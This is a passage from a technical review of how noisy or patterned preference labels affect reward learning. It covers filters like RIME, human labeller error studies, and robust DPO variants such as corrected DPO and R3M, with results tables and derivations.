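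With up to 30% of answers flipped, LiRE lost less performance than the same reward formula trained on separate pairs. On a task in which a robot arm pulls a lever, LiRE had 96% success without flips, against 70% for separate pairs. That lead helps explain why LiRE with 30% flips still did better than separate pairs with none. When clips are ranked, one wrong answer early in the search can put a clip in the wrong half of the list and so produce many wrong pairs. LiRE learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, so its results are not directly comparable with RIME's.

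R2N deals with noise in the agent's observations rather than in the labels. *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity* (2024) studies agents whose observations include many extra inputs that are random numbers. A reward model fitted to few comparisons can easily find a chance link between such an input and the labels. During training, R2N cuts the networks' connections to irrelevant inputs and strengthens those to useful ones. *Dynamic Sparsity for Robust Preference Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports higher returns than the baseline at every number of comparisons tested, and a significant gain when the share of useless inputs was large. R2N worked best when both the reward model and the policy's networks could drop connections. It makes chance patterns harder to learn but cannot detect a wrong label.

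### Errors that depend on what the teacher sees

RIME, TREND and LiRE were all tuned or tested mainly on random flips. Li and colleagues asked how RIME copes with feature-dependent noise. They kept the overall error rate at 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% and changed which pairs the errors fell on:

- Similarity noise falls on trajectories that resemble each other. One version measures the distance between the raw trajectories, and another first compresses each trajectory into a short vector with a neural network and measures the distance between the vectors.
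- Magnitude noise depends on how large some physical feature is, such as the torque on the joints or, for a robot arm, how far the hand moves.
- Margin noise falls on pairs to which the reward model gives nearly the same predicted reward, so the teacher errs where the learner is also unsure. Li and colleagues also call it uncertainty-aware noise.
- Hybrid noise combines margin noise with similarity or magnitude noise, and a weight $\alpha$ sets how much each part counts.
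- Adversarial noise uses the true labels to choose flips that should defeat a divergence filter like RIME's.
- Language model noise has no formula. It consists of whatever mistakes a vision-language model makes when it labels the pairs.

Margin noise affects pairs that the reward model scores as about equal. Early in training, these can include pairs that actually differ enormously. Margin noise therefore differs from the near-tie errors in Yu's LunarLander experiment, which did little damage and fell on pairs that really were nearly equal.

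### Results on walking and running

Li and colleagues ran RIME with five seeds per setting. They also ran PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, which have no filter. SURF uses the reward model to label extra pairs, and RUNE encourages the agent to explore where several reward models disagree. The table gives the mean final returns of RIME and PEBBLE in two of the settings, but it has no PEBBLE figure for adversarial noise.

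| Noise | HalfCheetah, 40%: RIME | HalfCheetah, 40%: PEBBLE | Walker, 30%: RIME | Walker, 30%: PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 309 | 234 | 363 | 535 |
| Similarity (raw distance) | 270 | 231 | 517 | 361 |
| Similarity (compressed) | 212 | 239 | 663 | 196 |
| Magnitude | 114 | 135 | 625 | 209 |
| Margin | 2 | 188 | 498 | 280 |
| Magnitude hybrid | 79 | 56 | 338 | 216 |
| Similarity hybrid (raw distance) | 0 | 280 | 369 | 391 |
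| Similarity hybrid (compressed) | 251 | 344 | 267 | 428 |
| Adversarial | 26 | — | 550 | — |

On HalfCheetah, RIME learned something with 40% random flips but nothing with one of the hybrid noise types at the same rate. PEBBLE reached 280 with that hybrid, so the labels still contained enough information to learn from. RIME also collapsed under margin noise, while PEBBLE reached 188. These comparisons don't completely isolate the filter, because RIME also has the warm start and noise that depends on the reward model affects different pairs in each method. Still, the gap between 280 and zero is hard to explain if the filter was helping.

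On Walker, by contrast, RIME handled most kinds of patterned noise better than random flips. Even adversarial noise, which was meant to defeat RIME, gave higher returns than random flips at all four error rates. RIME also beat PEBBLE by wide margins under similarity and magnitude noise. Across eight kinds of patterned noise (two similarity measures, magnitude, margin, three hybrids and adversarial), RIME's mean return was lower than under random flips in 30 of 32 comparisons on HalfCheetah and 24 of 32 on Quadruped, but only 11 of 32 on Walker. The effect was most consistent at low error rates, with patterned errors doing more harm than random flips in 20 of 24 comparisons across the three robots at 10%.

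Some of these differences are surely due to chance. On Quadruped at 10%, RIME's return was 575 with random flips and 402 with compressed-similarity noise, but the standard deviation was about 270 in both cases. The comparison also unfairly favored the magnitude hybrid, because Li and colleagues tried several values of $\alpha$ for each robot and error rate and reported the one they judged best. With enough values, one will often look worse than random flips by chance.

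Li and colleagues conclude that RIME is not consistently the best method. By their count, it was not the best in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. RIME does better when the methods are compared by the mean returns in the paper. Counting random flips and the seven patterned types for which all four methods have figures, it had the highest mean in 6 of 32 cases on HalfCheetah, 16 of 32 on Walker and 23 of 32 on Quadruped. By either measure, RIME can't be expected to be the best method on a new task. On HalfCheetah, RUNE was the most stable of the four and SURF was often the worst, plausibly because SURF's extra labels copy the reward model's mistakes.

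The evaluation also casts doubt on RIME's Walker results with random flips. With 1,000 comparisons, 30% of them flipped, Cheng and colleagues reported a return of 741 for RIME and 431 for PEBBLE. With the same number of comparisons, Li and colleagues got 363 for RIME and 535 for PEBBLE. Li and colleagues adjusted some training settings for each task, which might account for part of the difference. On Quadruped at the same error rate, RIME's return was about 300 in both studies.

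### Results on the robot arm

On Button Press, RIME's advantage with random flips was as large as any in the original work. At 30% flips, its return was 2,782, compared with 259 for PEBBLE. Patterned noise reduced that lead but did not always eliminate it. Under margin noise, RIME still led at 30%, with a return of 865 to PEBBLE's 518, but at 40% it trailed, with 68 to PEBBLE's 293.

Across Button Press, Sweep Into and Hammer, patterned noise was worse for RIME than random flips in about four out of five comparisons. The main exception was magnitude noise, which was less harmful than random flips in eight of nine comparisons at error rates of 20% and above. On Sweep Into at 30%, RIME's return was 3,897 with magnitude noise and 1,718 with random flips. Similarity noise did more harm than one might expect, reducing RIME's return on Hammer at 10% errors from 4,058 to 1,378. Similarity may be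 a poor guide to quality on that task, since two hammer swings can look almost the same even if only one hits the screw.

No kind of noise was reliably the hardest. PEBBLE did worse with the magnitude hybrid than with random flips in 11 of 12 comparisons on the walking and running robots, but in only 3 of 12 on the robot arm. A designer who tested a method on one robot with one pattern of errors would learn little about how it performs on other robots or with other patterns.

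### Qwen as the teacher

To see what error patterns a real labeller produces, Li and colleagues had three sizes of Qwen 2.5 VL, a vision-language model with downloadable weights, compare pairs of images. The model described the images, then said which was closer to the task's goal. They excluded pairs from training if the model saw no difference. The tasks were CartPole, in which a cart has to keep a pole upright, and Soccer, in which a robot arm has to push a ball into a goal. For comparison, they also trained agents on labels flipped at random, with the same error rate. Higher returns are better, so negative returns are better the closer they are to zero.

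| Task | Model size (billions of parameters) | Error rate | Return, Qwen's labels | Return, random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 7 | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| | 32 | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| | 72 | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer | 7 | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| | 32 | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| | 72 | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

The smallest model was wrong on nearly half the CartPole pairs, yet the agent still learned, whereas it failed completely when labels were flipped at random at the same rate. Most of Qwen's mistakes were on images that looked alike, such as a pole leaning left in one and right by almost the same angle in the other. It labeled most of the clear cases correctly, which was enough for the agent to learn that upright is good. Qwen's errors naturally followed the benign pattern that Yu produced on purpose.

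Soccer is harder to judge from an image. In one example, Qwen described the ball as out of view when it was already in the goal. No agent solved the task with either Qwen's labels or randomly flipped ones, so the Soccer results provide little evidence about which kind of error is worse.

Li and colleagues ran the two larger models with only one seed each, so the results at the table's lower error rates deserve less weight. This applies to the odd result that 7% errors from Qwen hurt performance on CartPole more than 7% random flips did. It also applies to their observation that the smallest model led to the fastest learning, although training with that model gave the lowest final return of the three on CartPole.

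### Why the filter lets patterned errors through

RIME works when the reward model's predictions are more reliable than the labels they are used to filter. This is likely when the label errors are random. If 30% of labels are flipped at random, about 70% of the labels in any group of similar pairs are right, and a reward model that follows the majority will disagree with most of the wrong ones. RIME then filters out those wrong labels because they have a large divergence from the model's predictions.

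In the earlier example, a teacher mislabels 60% of the pairs in which one clip shows a flailing robot. The first update uses every label, so the reward model learns to give a probability of about 60% to flailing being better. A wrong label on such a pair then has a divergence of $-\ln 0.6$, or 0.51, while a correct label has a divergence of $-\ln 0.4$, or 0.92. On Button Press with 30% errors, RIME's moving threshold settled at 0.711. At that threshold, the filter would keep all the wrong labels on flailing pairs and discard all the correct ones. Training on the remaining labels would raise the probability the reward model gives to flailing being better. If its probability for the correct answer fell below one in a thousand, RIME would start reversing correct labels.

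Margin noise gets through the filter for a simpler reason. When the reward model is undecided, either label has a divergence of 0.693, which is below both 0.711 and the 0.972 at which the threshold settled on Walker. The filter therefore passes every label on an undecided pair, and those are exactly the pairs on which this teacher errs. Training on each wrong label then moves the reward model toward the wrong answer, so by the next update the label agrees with the prediction and looks more trustworthy.

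Patterned errors do not always defeat the filter. Suppose the teacher errs only when the joint torques are large, and the reward model learns what good walking looks like from the correct labels on gentler movement. If that learning carries over to the high-torque pairs, the wrong labels there will all contradict the model's predictions. Li and colleagues give a similar explanation for why magnitude noise is mild. They argue that errors tied to one visible feature are easier to detect than scattered ones, and that the pattern becomes clearer as the errors increase. On HalfCheetah at 40% noise, however, magnitude noise was far worse than random flips, so what the model learns from correct labels does not always carry over.

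TREND's exchange of pairs would probably not solve the problem. Its three reward models start from different weights, which helps when each has memorised different wrong labels, but they all learn from the same teacher. If the teacher prefers flailing, all three are likely to learn that preference and pass the wrong labels to one another. Demonstrations are a better safeguard because they come from outside the flawed comparisons.

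Li and colleagues tried one remedy that does not rely on the reward model's predictions. On Walker with similarity noise, they assumed that the designer knows the teacher confuses similar trajectories, and they gave little or no weight to the most similar pairs. When they also knew the error rate and removed that share of pairs, the agent did better than with RIME alone at every rate. When they didn't know it, they trained on only the least similar half of the pairs. The agent still did better than with RIME at 30% and 40% errors, although this discarded many correct labels.

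## Comparisons made by people

Many methods get less testing with people than RIME, which was tested with five students. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024. Fewer than half tested their algorithm with people other than the authors. Of the studies that involved people, only 41% included non-experts, and none described its participants in enough detail to show whom the results might apply to.

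Testing only with scripted teachers does no harm if they predict the results with human teachers. In the few studies that measured people, scripted teachers often predicted which of two methods would do better, but they poorly predicted how often people would contradict the programmed reward and why.

### Which results carry over

Muslimani and Taylor's method, SDP, gives random behaviour the lowest possible reward before any feedback arrives, so the reward model starts with examples of failure. They added SDP to four existing methods and tested each on nine tasks, with a script giving the feedback. SDP improved learning significantly in 23 of the 36 combinations and never made it significantly worse. Sixteen people then each trained two simulated agents, one with SDP and one with PEBBLE, to swing up either a pendulum or a pole attached to a cart. SDP did better than PEBBLE on both tasks,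 in either final performance or learning speed. On the cart task, it performed about equally well with people and with the script.

Muslimani and Taylor chose these easy tasks because 40 to 48 comparisons are enough to solve them. Twelve of the 16 participants had a background in AI or machine learning. The results did not differ significantly by age, gender or education, but the oldest group had only three people, so only a very large difference would have shown up.

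Two earlier studies of agents that learn from recorded behaviour are less reassuring. *Preference Transformer* (2023) measured how often human labellers agreed with a script that always picks the clip with more reward. In one pair of clips from AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must navigate a maze, the human labeller chose the right clip by noticing which way the robot was heading, while the script chose the wrong one because it only added up rewards. The paper warns that evaluation with scripted teachers can mislead.

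*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) compared three algorithms using labels from people and labels from a script that never contradicted the programmed reward. The paper's own method, DPPO, gave similar results with both. So did the reward model from *Preference Transformer* when IQL, a standard algorithm for learning from recordings, trained the policy. When CQL trained the policy instead, the same reward model did much worse with the script's labels than with people's. Adding random errors to the script, as Lee and colleagues do in B-Pref, would probably have made it an even poorer substitute for people.

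### Ten experts and a written rule

The most direct measurement of human error comes from Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They recruited ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning to teach Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to move forward. They told everyone that the robot's centre should move to the right, that moving left is worse than not moving, and that if two clips are roughly tied, the one with the higher centre wins.

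Each expert used two tools, and Kompatscher and colleagues varied which came first. The standard tool shows two clips, and the expert picks the better one. The interactive tool displays a whole round of clips in a circular chart that groups similar behaviour. The expert picks two groups and says which is better, and the software turns that answer into several comparisons by pairing clips across the groups. With each tool, the experts gave feedback for seven rounds of three minutes. After each round, the models trained for about two minutes and produced new clips.

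Kompatscher and colleagues had also run both methods with simulated teachers, which add random noise to a clip's true return or a group's average return before choosing.

| Measure | Pairwise | Interactive groupwise |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' error rate | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Final reward on Hopper, taught by experts | 648 | 1,043 |
| Final reward on Hopper, taught by simulated teachers | 1,221 | 2,053 |

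In the same 21 minutes, the experts produced 86.7% more comparisons with the interactive tool. For every 100 comparisons they made with the standard tool, about 13 of them wrong, they made about 187 with the interactive tool, about 20 of them wrong. The number of correct comparisons nearly doubled, from about 87 to 167. The errors also come in clumps, because one wrong answer about two groups can mislabel several pairs at once.

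The interactive tool produced the better policy in seven of the ten sessions, but with so few people the difference in reward was not statistically significant. The study also does not show that fewer errors led to better policies, because the experts also gave more comparisons and could choose which clips to compare. In the simulations, the interactive method performed significantly better than the pairwise one across six tasks, but the difference was not significant when both had the same number of comparisons.

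Both effects had the same direction with simulated teachers as with the experts. The simulated teachers made slightly fewer errors when comparing groups, and the interactive method raised Hopper's reward by 68% with them, compared with 61% with the experts. Results varied so much between runs that the closeness of these two figures may be luck. Rewards were about twice as high in the simulations as with the experts, so the simulations were a poor guide to absolute performance. The simulated user of the interactive tool also had an unfair advantage, because it picked groups by their true returns, which a person can't see.

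### When most labels contradict the reward

A rate of 12.8% is close to the 10% that B-Pref assumes. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found far higher rates in human labels collected for *Preference Transformer*. The labels cover recordings of Adroit, a simulated robot hand, trying to turn a pen to a target orientation. The programmed reward contradicted 60% of the labels in the pen-human dataset and 55% in the pen-cloned dataset.

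Someone who guessed every time would contradict the reward in about half the pairs. Tiredness and carelessness push the rate of disagreement towards 50%, but not above it. Unless the labellers' rate was above 50% by chance, they were consistently judging something the reward doesn't measure, or had misunderstood what to look for.

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of so much noise by flipping a growing share of a scripted teacher's labels on four Quadruped tasks. Their method first learns from unlabelled recordings how states lead to one another, then uses the comparisons to infer which kind of behaviour to pursue. It still beat the competing methods with 20% of labels flipped. As the share approached 50%, both their method and DPPO got worse, and their method's lead shrank. They conclude that the quality of the human labels is the main limit on their method's performance with the pen.

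The pen results don't fit that explanation well. If the contradictions were random flips, a rate above 50% would teach an agent to prefer the worse clip, as in the earlier example with a 60% flip rate. But when trained on the human labels, Yang and colleagues' method scored 70.2 on pen-human and 89.0 on pen-cloned, and DPPO scored 76.3 and 75.1.

Perhaps the labels contributed little, and the policies did well by staying close to the recorded behaviour. Agents trained on some of the data in D4RL, the collection that includes the pen recordings, can do well even when the reward is wrong. Yang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on other data to avoid this known problem. For the pen, their method also trains the policy partly to copy the recordings. Good recordings don't guarantee success, though, since LiRE scored only 4.5 and 14.4 on the same two datasets. Yang and colleagues attribute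 its low scores to how it builds ranked lists, which requires the same clips to appear in many comparisons.

Alternatively, the labels may have been informative, but by a different standard from the summed reward. Reversing every label would help show which explanation is right. If the programmed reward is the right standard, the reversal would cut a 60% error rate to 40%, and the policy should improve. If the policy stayed the same, its performance would come mostly from the recordings. If it got worse, the people had been judging something useful.

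### A mistake or a different judgment

All these error rates count a label as wrong if it contradicts the programmed reward. Such a label may be a slip, such as pressing the wrong key or overlooking a fall, or a considered judgment the reward doesn't capture. The errors in the 12.8% on Hopper are probably mostly slips, because the experts had an explicit rule to apply, but an expert who applied it correctly would still be counted as wrong wherever the rule and the reward disagreed. Differences of opinion may account for a larger share of the nearly 40% in RIME's backflip test.

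In *Residual Reward Models*, five volunteers compared clips of a simulated robot arm opening a window. The screen displayed each clip's total reward as a hint for close calls, so the volunteers could hardly have been mistaken about which clip scored higher. Yet in pairs like the one the paper illustrates, most of them preferred the clip with the lower total because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy or indirect. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, so such choices may have been rare.

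The method in that paper adds a learned correction to a rough reward written in advance. With 400 comparisons from the volunteers, it learned faster than PEBBLE and succeeded more often. Tests with scripted teachers had produced the same ranking. On Button Press with 10% of labels flipped, three versions of the method succeeded between 47% and 99% of the time, while the same learning algorithm without the rough reward succeeded 16% of the time. The human test measured success only by whether the arm opened the window, so it would not have shown whether the volunteers also taught the arm to move more gracefully.

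A designer should respond differently to mistakes and disagreements. Discarding suspect labels, as RIME's filter does, makes sense if they are mistakes, but if they express a real preference, the filter removes the information the designer wanted from people. Mistakes also tend to cancel out as more labels are collected, whereas averaging the labels of two people who want different things produces a compromise that may suit neither.

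Showing the same person the same pair again can help distinguish a slip from a preference, because a preference should recur and a slip probably won't. However, someone who misunderstood the instructions would repeat the error, and preferences can change between the two showings. Asking people to explain their repeated contradictions would catch some of the misunderstandings.

In simulation, it is easy to separate errors from differences in users' standards, because a program like Kim and colleagues' sets each user's standard and then adds the errors. Two simulated users can therefore disagree without either being wrong. Errors are harder to identify in real people's comparisons because nobody has a record of what each person wanted.

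Some experiments avoid the problem by treating human labels as clean and adding errors to them. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* flips 10%, 20% or 40% of people's preferences, then scores the trained policies by the programmed reward. The paper justifies this by noting that the labellers' instructions closely matched that reward. For example, both favoured speed and stability for a hopping robot. This is reasonable, but people with clear instructions still sometimes contradict the reward. If they do so at the 12.8% rate of Kompatscher and colleagues' experts, flipping 20% of their labels gives a total error rate of $0.128 \times 0.8 + 0.872 \times 0.2$, or about 28%. Nobody has measured how far the true error rate exceeds the stated one.

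### Ratings from eight people

People also differ in how they use a scale. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, asked eight participants to rate clips of Hopper and of Reacher, a simulated arm that has to touch a target and stay there. Each participant chose how many rating classes to use, from 4 to 12. They often gave different ratings to clips with nearly the same programmed return, which a scripted rater would rarely do.

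Despite these differences, human ratings worked almost as well as simulated ones. Agents trained on simulated ratings did better on Reacher, but Kharyal and colleagues describe the gap as small. Their method, R4, also outperformed an older rating method on the human data, with a final return of 1,410 against 724 on Hopper and −27.7 against −44.6 on Reacher.

R4 repeatedly takes one clip from each rating class, ranks the clips by predicted return and penalises the squared difference between each clip's rank and its rating. Kharyal and colleagues analyse what happens when the ratings are noisy. Write $\hat R$ for the predicted rank of a clip, $c$ for its noisy rating and $\mu$ for the average rating it would receive over many attempts. Leaving aside the randomness in which clips are drawn, the expected penalty is

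$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat R-c)^2\big]=(\hat R-\mu)^2+\mathrm{Var}(c)$$

The reward model can't change the second term, so the penalty is lowest when the predicted rank equals the average rating. Individual ratings can often be wrong without changing the learned order, as long as better clips still get higher ratings on average. Suppose a good clip gets a 3 two times out of three and a 1 otherwise, while a mediocre clip always gets a 2. The good clip averages 2.33 and still ranks higher. If it got a 3 only a third of the time, its average would fall to 1.67 and the order would reverse. That could happen because the rater is careless in a consistent way or actually prefers the other clip.

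Several features of the study made such reversals unlikely. Participants received a rough ranking of good and bad behaviour, which for Reacher put staying near the target above reaching it and then leaving. They could skip any clip they were unsure about. The clips came from an agent's whole training run, so many of them differed obviously in quality. Each participant's ratings also trained a separate reward model, so no model was trained on a mix of different people's standards. Christiano and colleagues' contractors, by contrast, supplied labels for a shared reward model, where inconsistency between them could do more harm.

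## Noisy comparisons in language model training

Datasets for training language models usually pool comparisons from many annotators, so the labels reflect both mistakes and differences of opinion. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates that more than 25% of the labels in Anthropic's popular helpful-and-harmless dialogue dataset are noisy. RIME and TREND try to filter out wrong labels. *PORT* (2026) lists filtering as one of three kinds of remedy for language models. The other two, label smoothing and reweighting, keep every comparison but change how much it affects the policy.

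### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from a common training goal, which is to raise the reward $r$ while keeping the policy $\pi$ close to the model it started from, $\pi_0$. If a parameter $\beta$ sets how much closeness counts, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}$. Rearranging that formula expresses an answer's reward through the ratio $\pi/\pi_0$, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The shared term cancels in a comparison, so the reward gap between answers A and B is

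$$z=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)}-\log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_0(B)}\right]$$

DPO puts this gap, $z$, into the Bradley–Terry formula. If the teacher chose A, the loss is $-\log\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic curve. DPO trains the policy directly on this loss, so a wrong label directly changes the policy.

### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, showed how to cancel the average effect of random flips. Suppose the teacher flips each label with probability $e$. For a given pair, let $a$ be the DPO loss with the correct label and $b$ the loss with the wrong one. Clean data would always give $a$, while noisy data give $b$ a share $e$ of the time, and nothing in the data shows when. It is still possible to compute the loss both ways, once for the label as given ($L$) and once for its reverse ($L'$),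 and to add the two with weights $u$ and $v$. The average over flips is then

$$a\,[(1-e)u+ev]+b\,[eu+(1-e)v]$$

This equals $a$ if the first bracket is 1 and the second is 0. Solving those two equations gives the corrected loss:

$$L_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{(1-e)\,L-e\,L'}{1-2e}$$

With $e=0.2$, the weights are 1.33 and −0.33. The average is $0.8\,(1.33a-0.33b)+0.2\,(1.33b-0.33a)$, in which the $b$ terms cancel and $a$ remains. For a policy that gives the better answer a 90% chance of winning, the numbers are:

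| Label | Share of labels | Plain DPO loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 0.105 | −0.627 |
| Flipped | 20% | 2.303 | 3.035 |
| Average | | 0.545 | 0.105 |

The correction works only on average. It adds $e/(1-2e)$, here a third, to the strength of every push, so a flipped pair pushes the policy in the wrong direction harder than it does under plain DPO. In the example, correctly labelled pairs push with strength 0.43 and flipped pairs with strength 1.23. Correct labels are four times as common, so the average push is 0.10 towards the better answer, as with clean data. Under plain DPO, the average push is 0.10 towards the worse answer, which lowers the policy's confidence back towards 80%.

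Label smoothing uses the same two losses but adds them, as $(1-e)L+eL'$. This stops the policy from becoming more than $1-e$ confident in any label, but it does not restore a reward gap that flipped labels have shrunk.

Chowdhury and colleagues compared the methods by training GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They flipped 40% of the 10,000 training comparisons. Corrected DPO reached a reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels, while plain DPO reached 0.88 and smoothing 0.83. When they instead fitted a reward model and trained with PPO, the correction again did best at 0.94, followed by smoothing at 0.87 and ordinary training at 0.78. The task suited the correction because the flips were random and they had removed pairs with nearly equal rewards.

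The flip rate in Anthropic's dialogues was assumed to be 10%. The corrected loss raised the win rate of Llama-2 7B, an open-weight model, against the dataset's preferred answers by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for plain DPO and 39.2% for DPO with smoothing.

They also proved a guarantee for a simplified class of policies, provided the starting model's answers are varied enough. With a flip rate of $e$, the bound on the error grows by a factor of $1/(1-2e)$, so reaching the same accuracy takes $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many comparisons. That is 2.8 times as many at a 20% flip rate, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

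Christiano and colleagues instead build the error rate into the predicted probability. Chowdhury and colleagues object that this method's average loss differs from the loss on clean labels, but it too recovers the true reward gap when the assumed error rate is correct. The film review test did not include this method.

### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

The guarantee assumes that the designer knows $e$. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation. If the designer assumes $\hat e$ and the true rate is $e$, the average corrected loss becomes

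$$\frac{1-\hat e-e}{1-2\hat e}\,a+\frac{e-\hat e}{1-2\hat e}\,b$$

An estimate that is too low leaves some weight on the wrong answer. Assuming 20% when the truth is 30% has the same effect as training on labels with 17% flips, which is still an improvement. An estimate that is too high gives the wrong answer a negative weight and makes the policy overconfident. Consider again the pair with a true gap of 1, for which an error-free teacher would choose the better clip 73% of the time:

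| Assumed flip rate | True flip rate | Fitted gap (true gap: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 0.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 20% | 10% | 1.44 |

For clearer pairs, overestimating the error rate is worse. If the assumed rate is 20% and the true rate is 10%, the average loss has no minimum on any pair where an error-free teacher would pick the better option more than 87.5% of the time. The loss keeps falling as the policy becomes more extreme, until training ends or something else stops it.

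Small errors in the assumed flip rate distort the loss more when the true rate is near one half. Assuming 47% when the true rate is 45% distorts it exactly as much as assuming 20% when no comparisons are flipped. At $e=0.45$ the weights are 5.5 and −4.5, and at one half the formula divides by zero.

A single error rate also fails when errors concentrate on one kind of pair. In the earlier example, the teacher mislabels 60% of the pairs that show a flailing robot, but only 6% of all pairs. Correcting for the true average of 6% changes the weight on the wrong answer for flailing pairs from 60% to 61%, so the agent still learns to flail. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead trains a network to estimate each example's flip probability from its content. For verifiers, the formula needs a different extension, with separate rates for false positives and false negatives.

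The correction can fall short in practice even when labels are flipped at random. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset and found that the corrected loss and label smoothing both slowed the decline in performance, but it still dropped noticeably at the higher rates. One reason may be that the policy memorises individual labels. Each pair usually appears with only one label, and the corrected loss on that pair falls without limit as the policy grows more confident in the label, whether or not the label is right. The effects of the flips cancel out only if what the policy learns from one pair carries over to others.

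Guarding against noisy labels can also lower performance when the data are clean. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports results for language models trained to write reward functions from health workers' instructions. Without added noise, plain DPO had a win rate of 55.0%, against 40.0% and 35.3% for two methods designed to handle unreliable labels. At the lower of two noise settings, plain DPO fell to 45.0%, while the other two methods rose to 54.8% and 63.9%.

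### A separate correction for each comparison

R3M, the method that Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, propose, does not need a flip rate. It gives every comparison $i$ its own correction $\delta_i$, which can explain away a label that the reward model would otherwise have to fit. If $g_i$ is the predicted reward gap in favour of the teacher's choice, the loss is

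$$-\log\sigma(g_i+\delta_i)+\lambda\,|\delta_i|$$

The penalty $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, keeps most corrections at zero. For a fixed reward model, the best correction has a simple formula, so computing it adds almost nothing to the cost of training:

$$\delta_i=\max\left\{0,\ \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}-g_i\right\}$$

The correction is above zero only if the reward model gives the teacher's choice a probability below $1-\lambda$, which is 30% when $\lambda=0.7$. Without a correction, a label with a predicted probability of 1% would pull on the reward model with strength 0.99. R3M limits the pull to 0.7, whereas Chowdhury and colleagues' loss would increase it above 0.99. R3M's limit is milder than RIME's filter, which would drop the label. But R3M also uses the reward model's own predictions to assess labels, so it shares RIME's weakness against patterned errors.

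Bukharin and colleagues prove that the learned reward can be as accurate as one learned from clean data, even if someone chose the wrong labels deliberately, provided that the share of wrong labels shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows. If the share stays at 10%, the error bound does not shrink to zero. The guarantee applies equally to ordinary training, because the theorem uses a penalty large enough to make all of R3M's corrections zero. It sets $\lambda=1/n$ for a loss averaged over $n$ comparisons, and at that setting any correction adds more to the penalty than it removes from the loss. Evidence for any advantage of R3M therefore has to come from the experiments, which use smaller penalties.

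Bukharin and colleagues tested three kinds of teacher in three robot simulations. One errs on near-ties, one is short-sighted like B-Pref's Myopic teacher, and one mislabels the clearest pairs, those with the largest true reward differences, which is the opposite of the benign pattern in Yu's LunarLander experiment. The table gives returns as a share of those from training on the true reward, averaged over ten seeds.

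| Robot | Loss | Clearest 6% flipped | Clearest 12.5% flipped | Clearest 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Ordinary | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| | R3M | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| Ant | Ordinary | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| | R3M | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Hopper | Ordinary | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| | R3M | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

R3M was usually better, but both losses failed when a quarter of the labels were wrong and the errors were in the clearest comparisons. Errors in near-ties did less damage, and R3M helped more with them, raising the return on Ant from 0.67 to 0.85 at the middle noise level. Bukharin and colleagues chose the training settings using the true return, which favours R3M because it has an extra setting to adjust.

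They then added the corrections to DPO and trained Llama-2 7B on human comparisons, without flipping any labels. Claude 3 Sonnet, another language model, judged the answers to 800 prompts per task against those of the starting model. R3M raised DPO's win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% on Anthropic's dialogues and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries of Reddit posts. With 800 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the gains are encouraging but not large. A simpler baseline trains once, drops the comparisons whose labels are probably wrong according to the first model, and trains again. It did slightly better on summaries (62.6%) but much worse on dialogues (55.1%), and it took twice the compute.

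R3M applied a correction to 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summary comparisons. Bukharin and colleagues take this as a sign that the summary data are noisier. But these shares depend on $\lambda$ and on the model's confidence, so they are not error rates. The 1.2% is also far below the estimates of more than 25% for the same dialogues.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) presents a newer method that goes further and can remove a label's influence entirely. It learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each comparison while training the policy. The language model's win rate did not fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%, and it stayed above that of plain DPO trained on clean labels. Unlike R3M's theory, the paper's theory covers a fixed share of flipped labels, but it requires a simple linear model and a first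 fit that already points in the right direction.

### How much noise ordinary training tolerates

Some data need no correction. Im and Li analysed plain DPO and two related losses in a setting where prompts form two clusters and the preferred answer depends on the cluster. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the share of new comparisons that the trained model gets wrong stays near zero until the flip rate comes close to one half. The limit moves closer to one half as the dataset grows. For overlapping clusters, the number of comparisons needed rises at least as fast as

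$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2(1-2e)^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\gamma$ measures how tight the clusters are. The dependence on $e$ is the same as in Chowdhury and colleagues' bound. Im and Li's result covers only a limited number of training steps, before the model has had time to fit every label.

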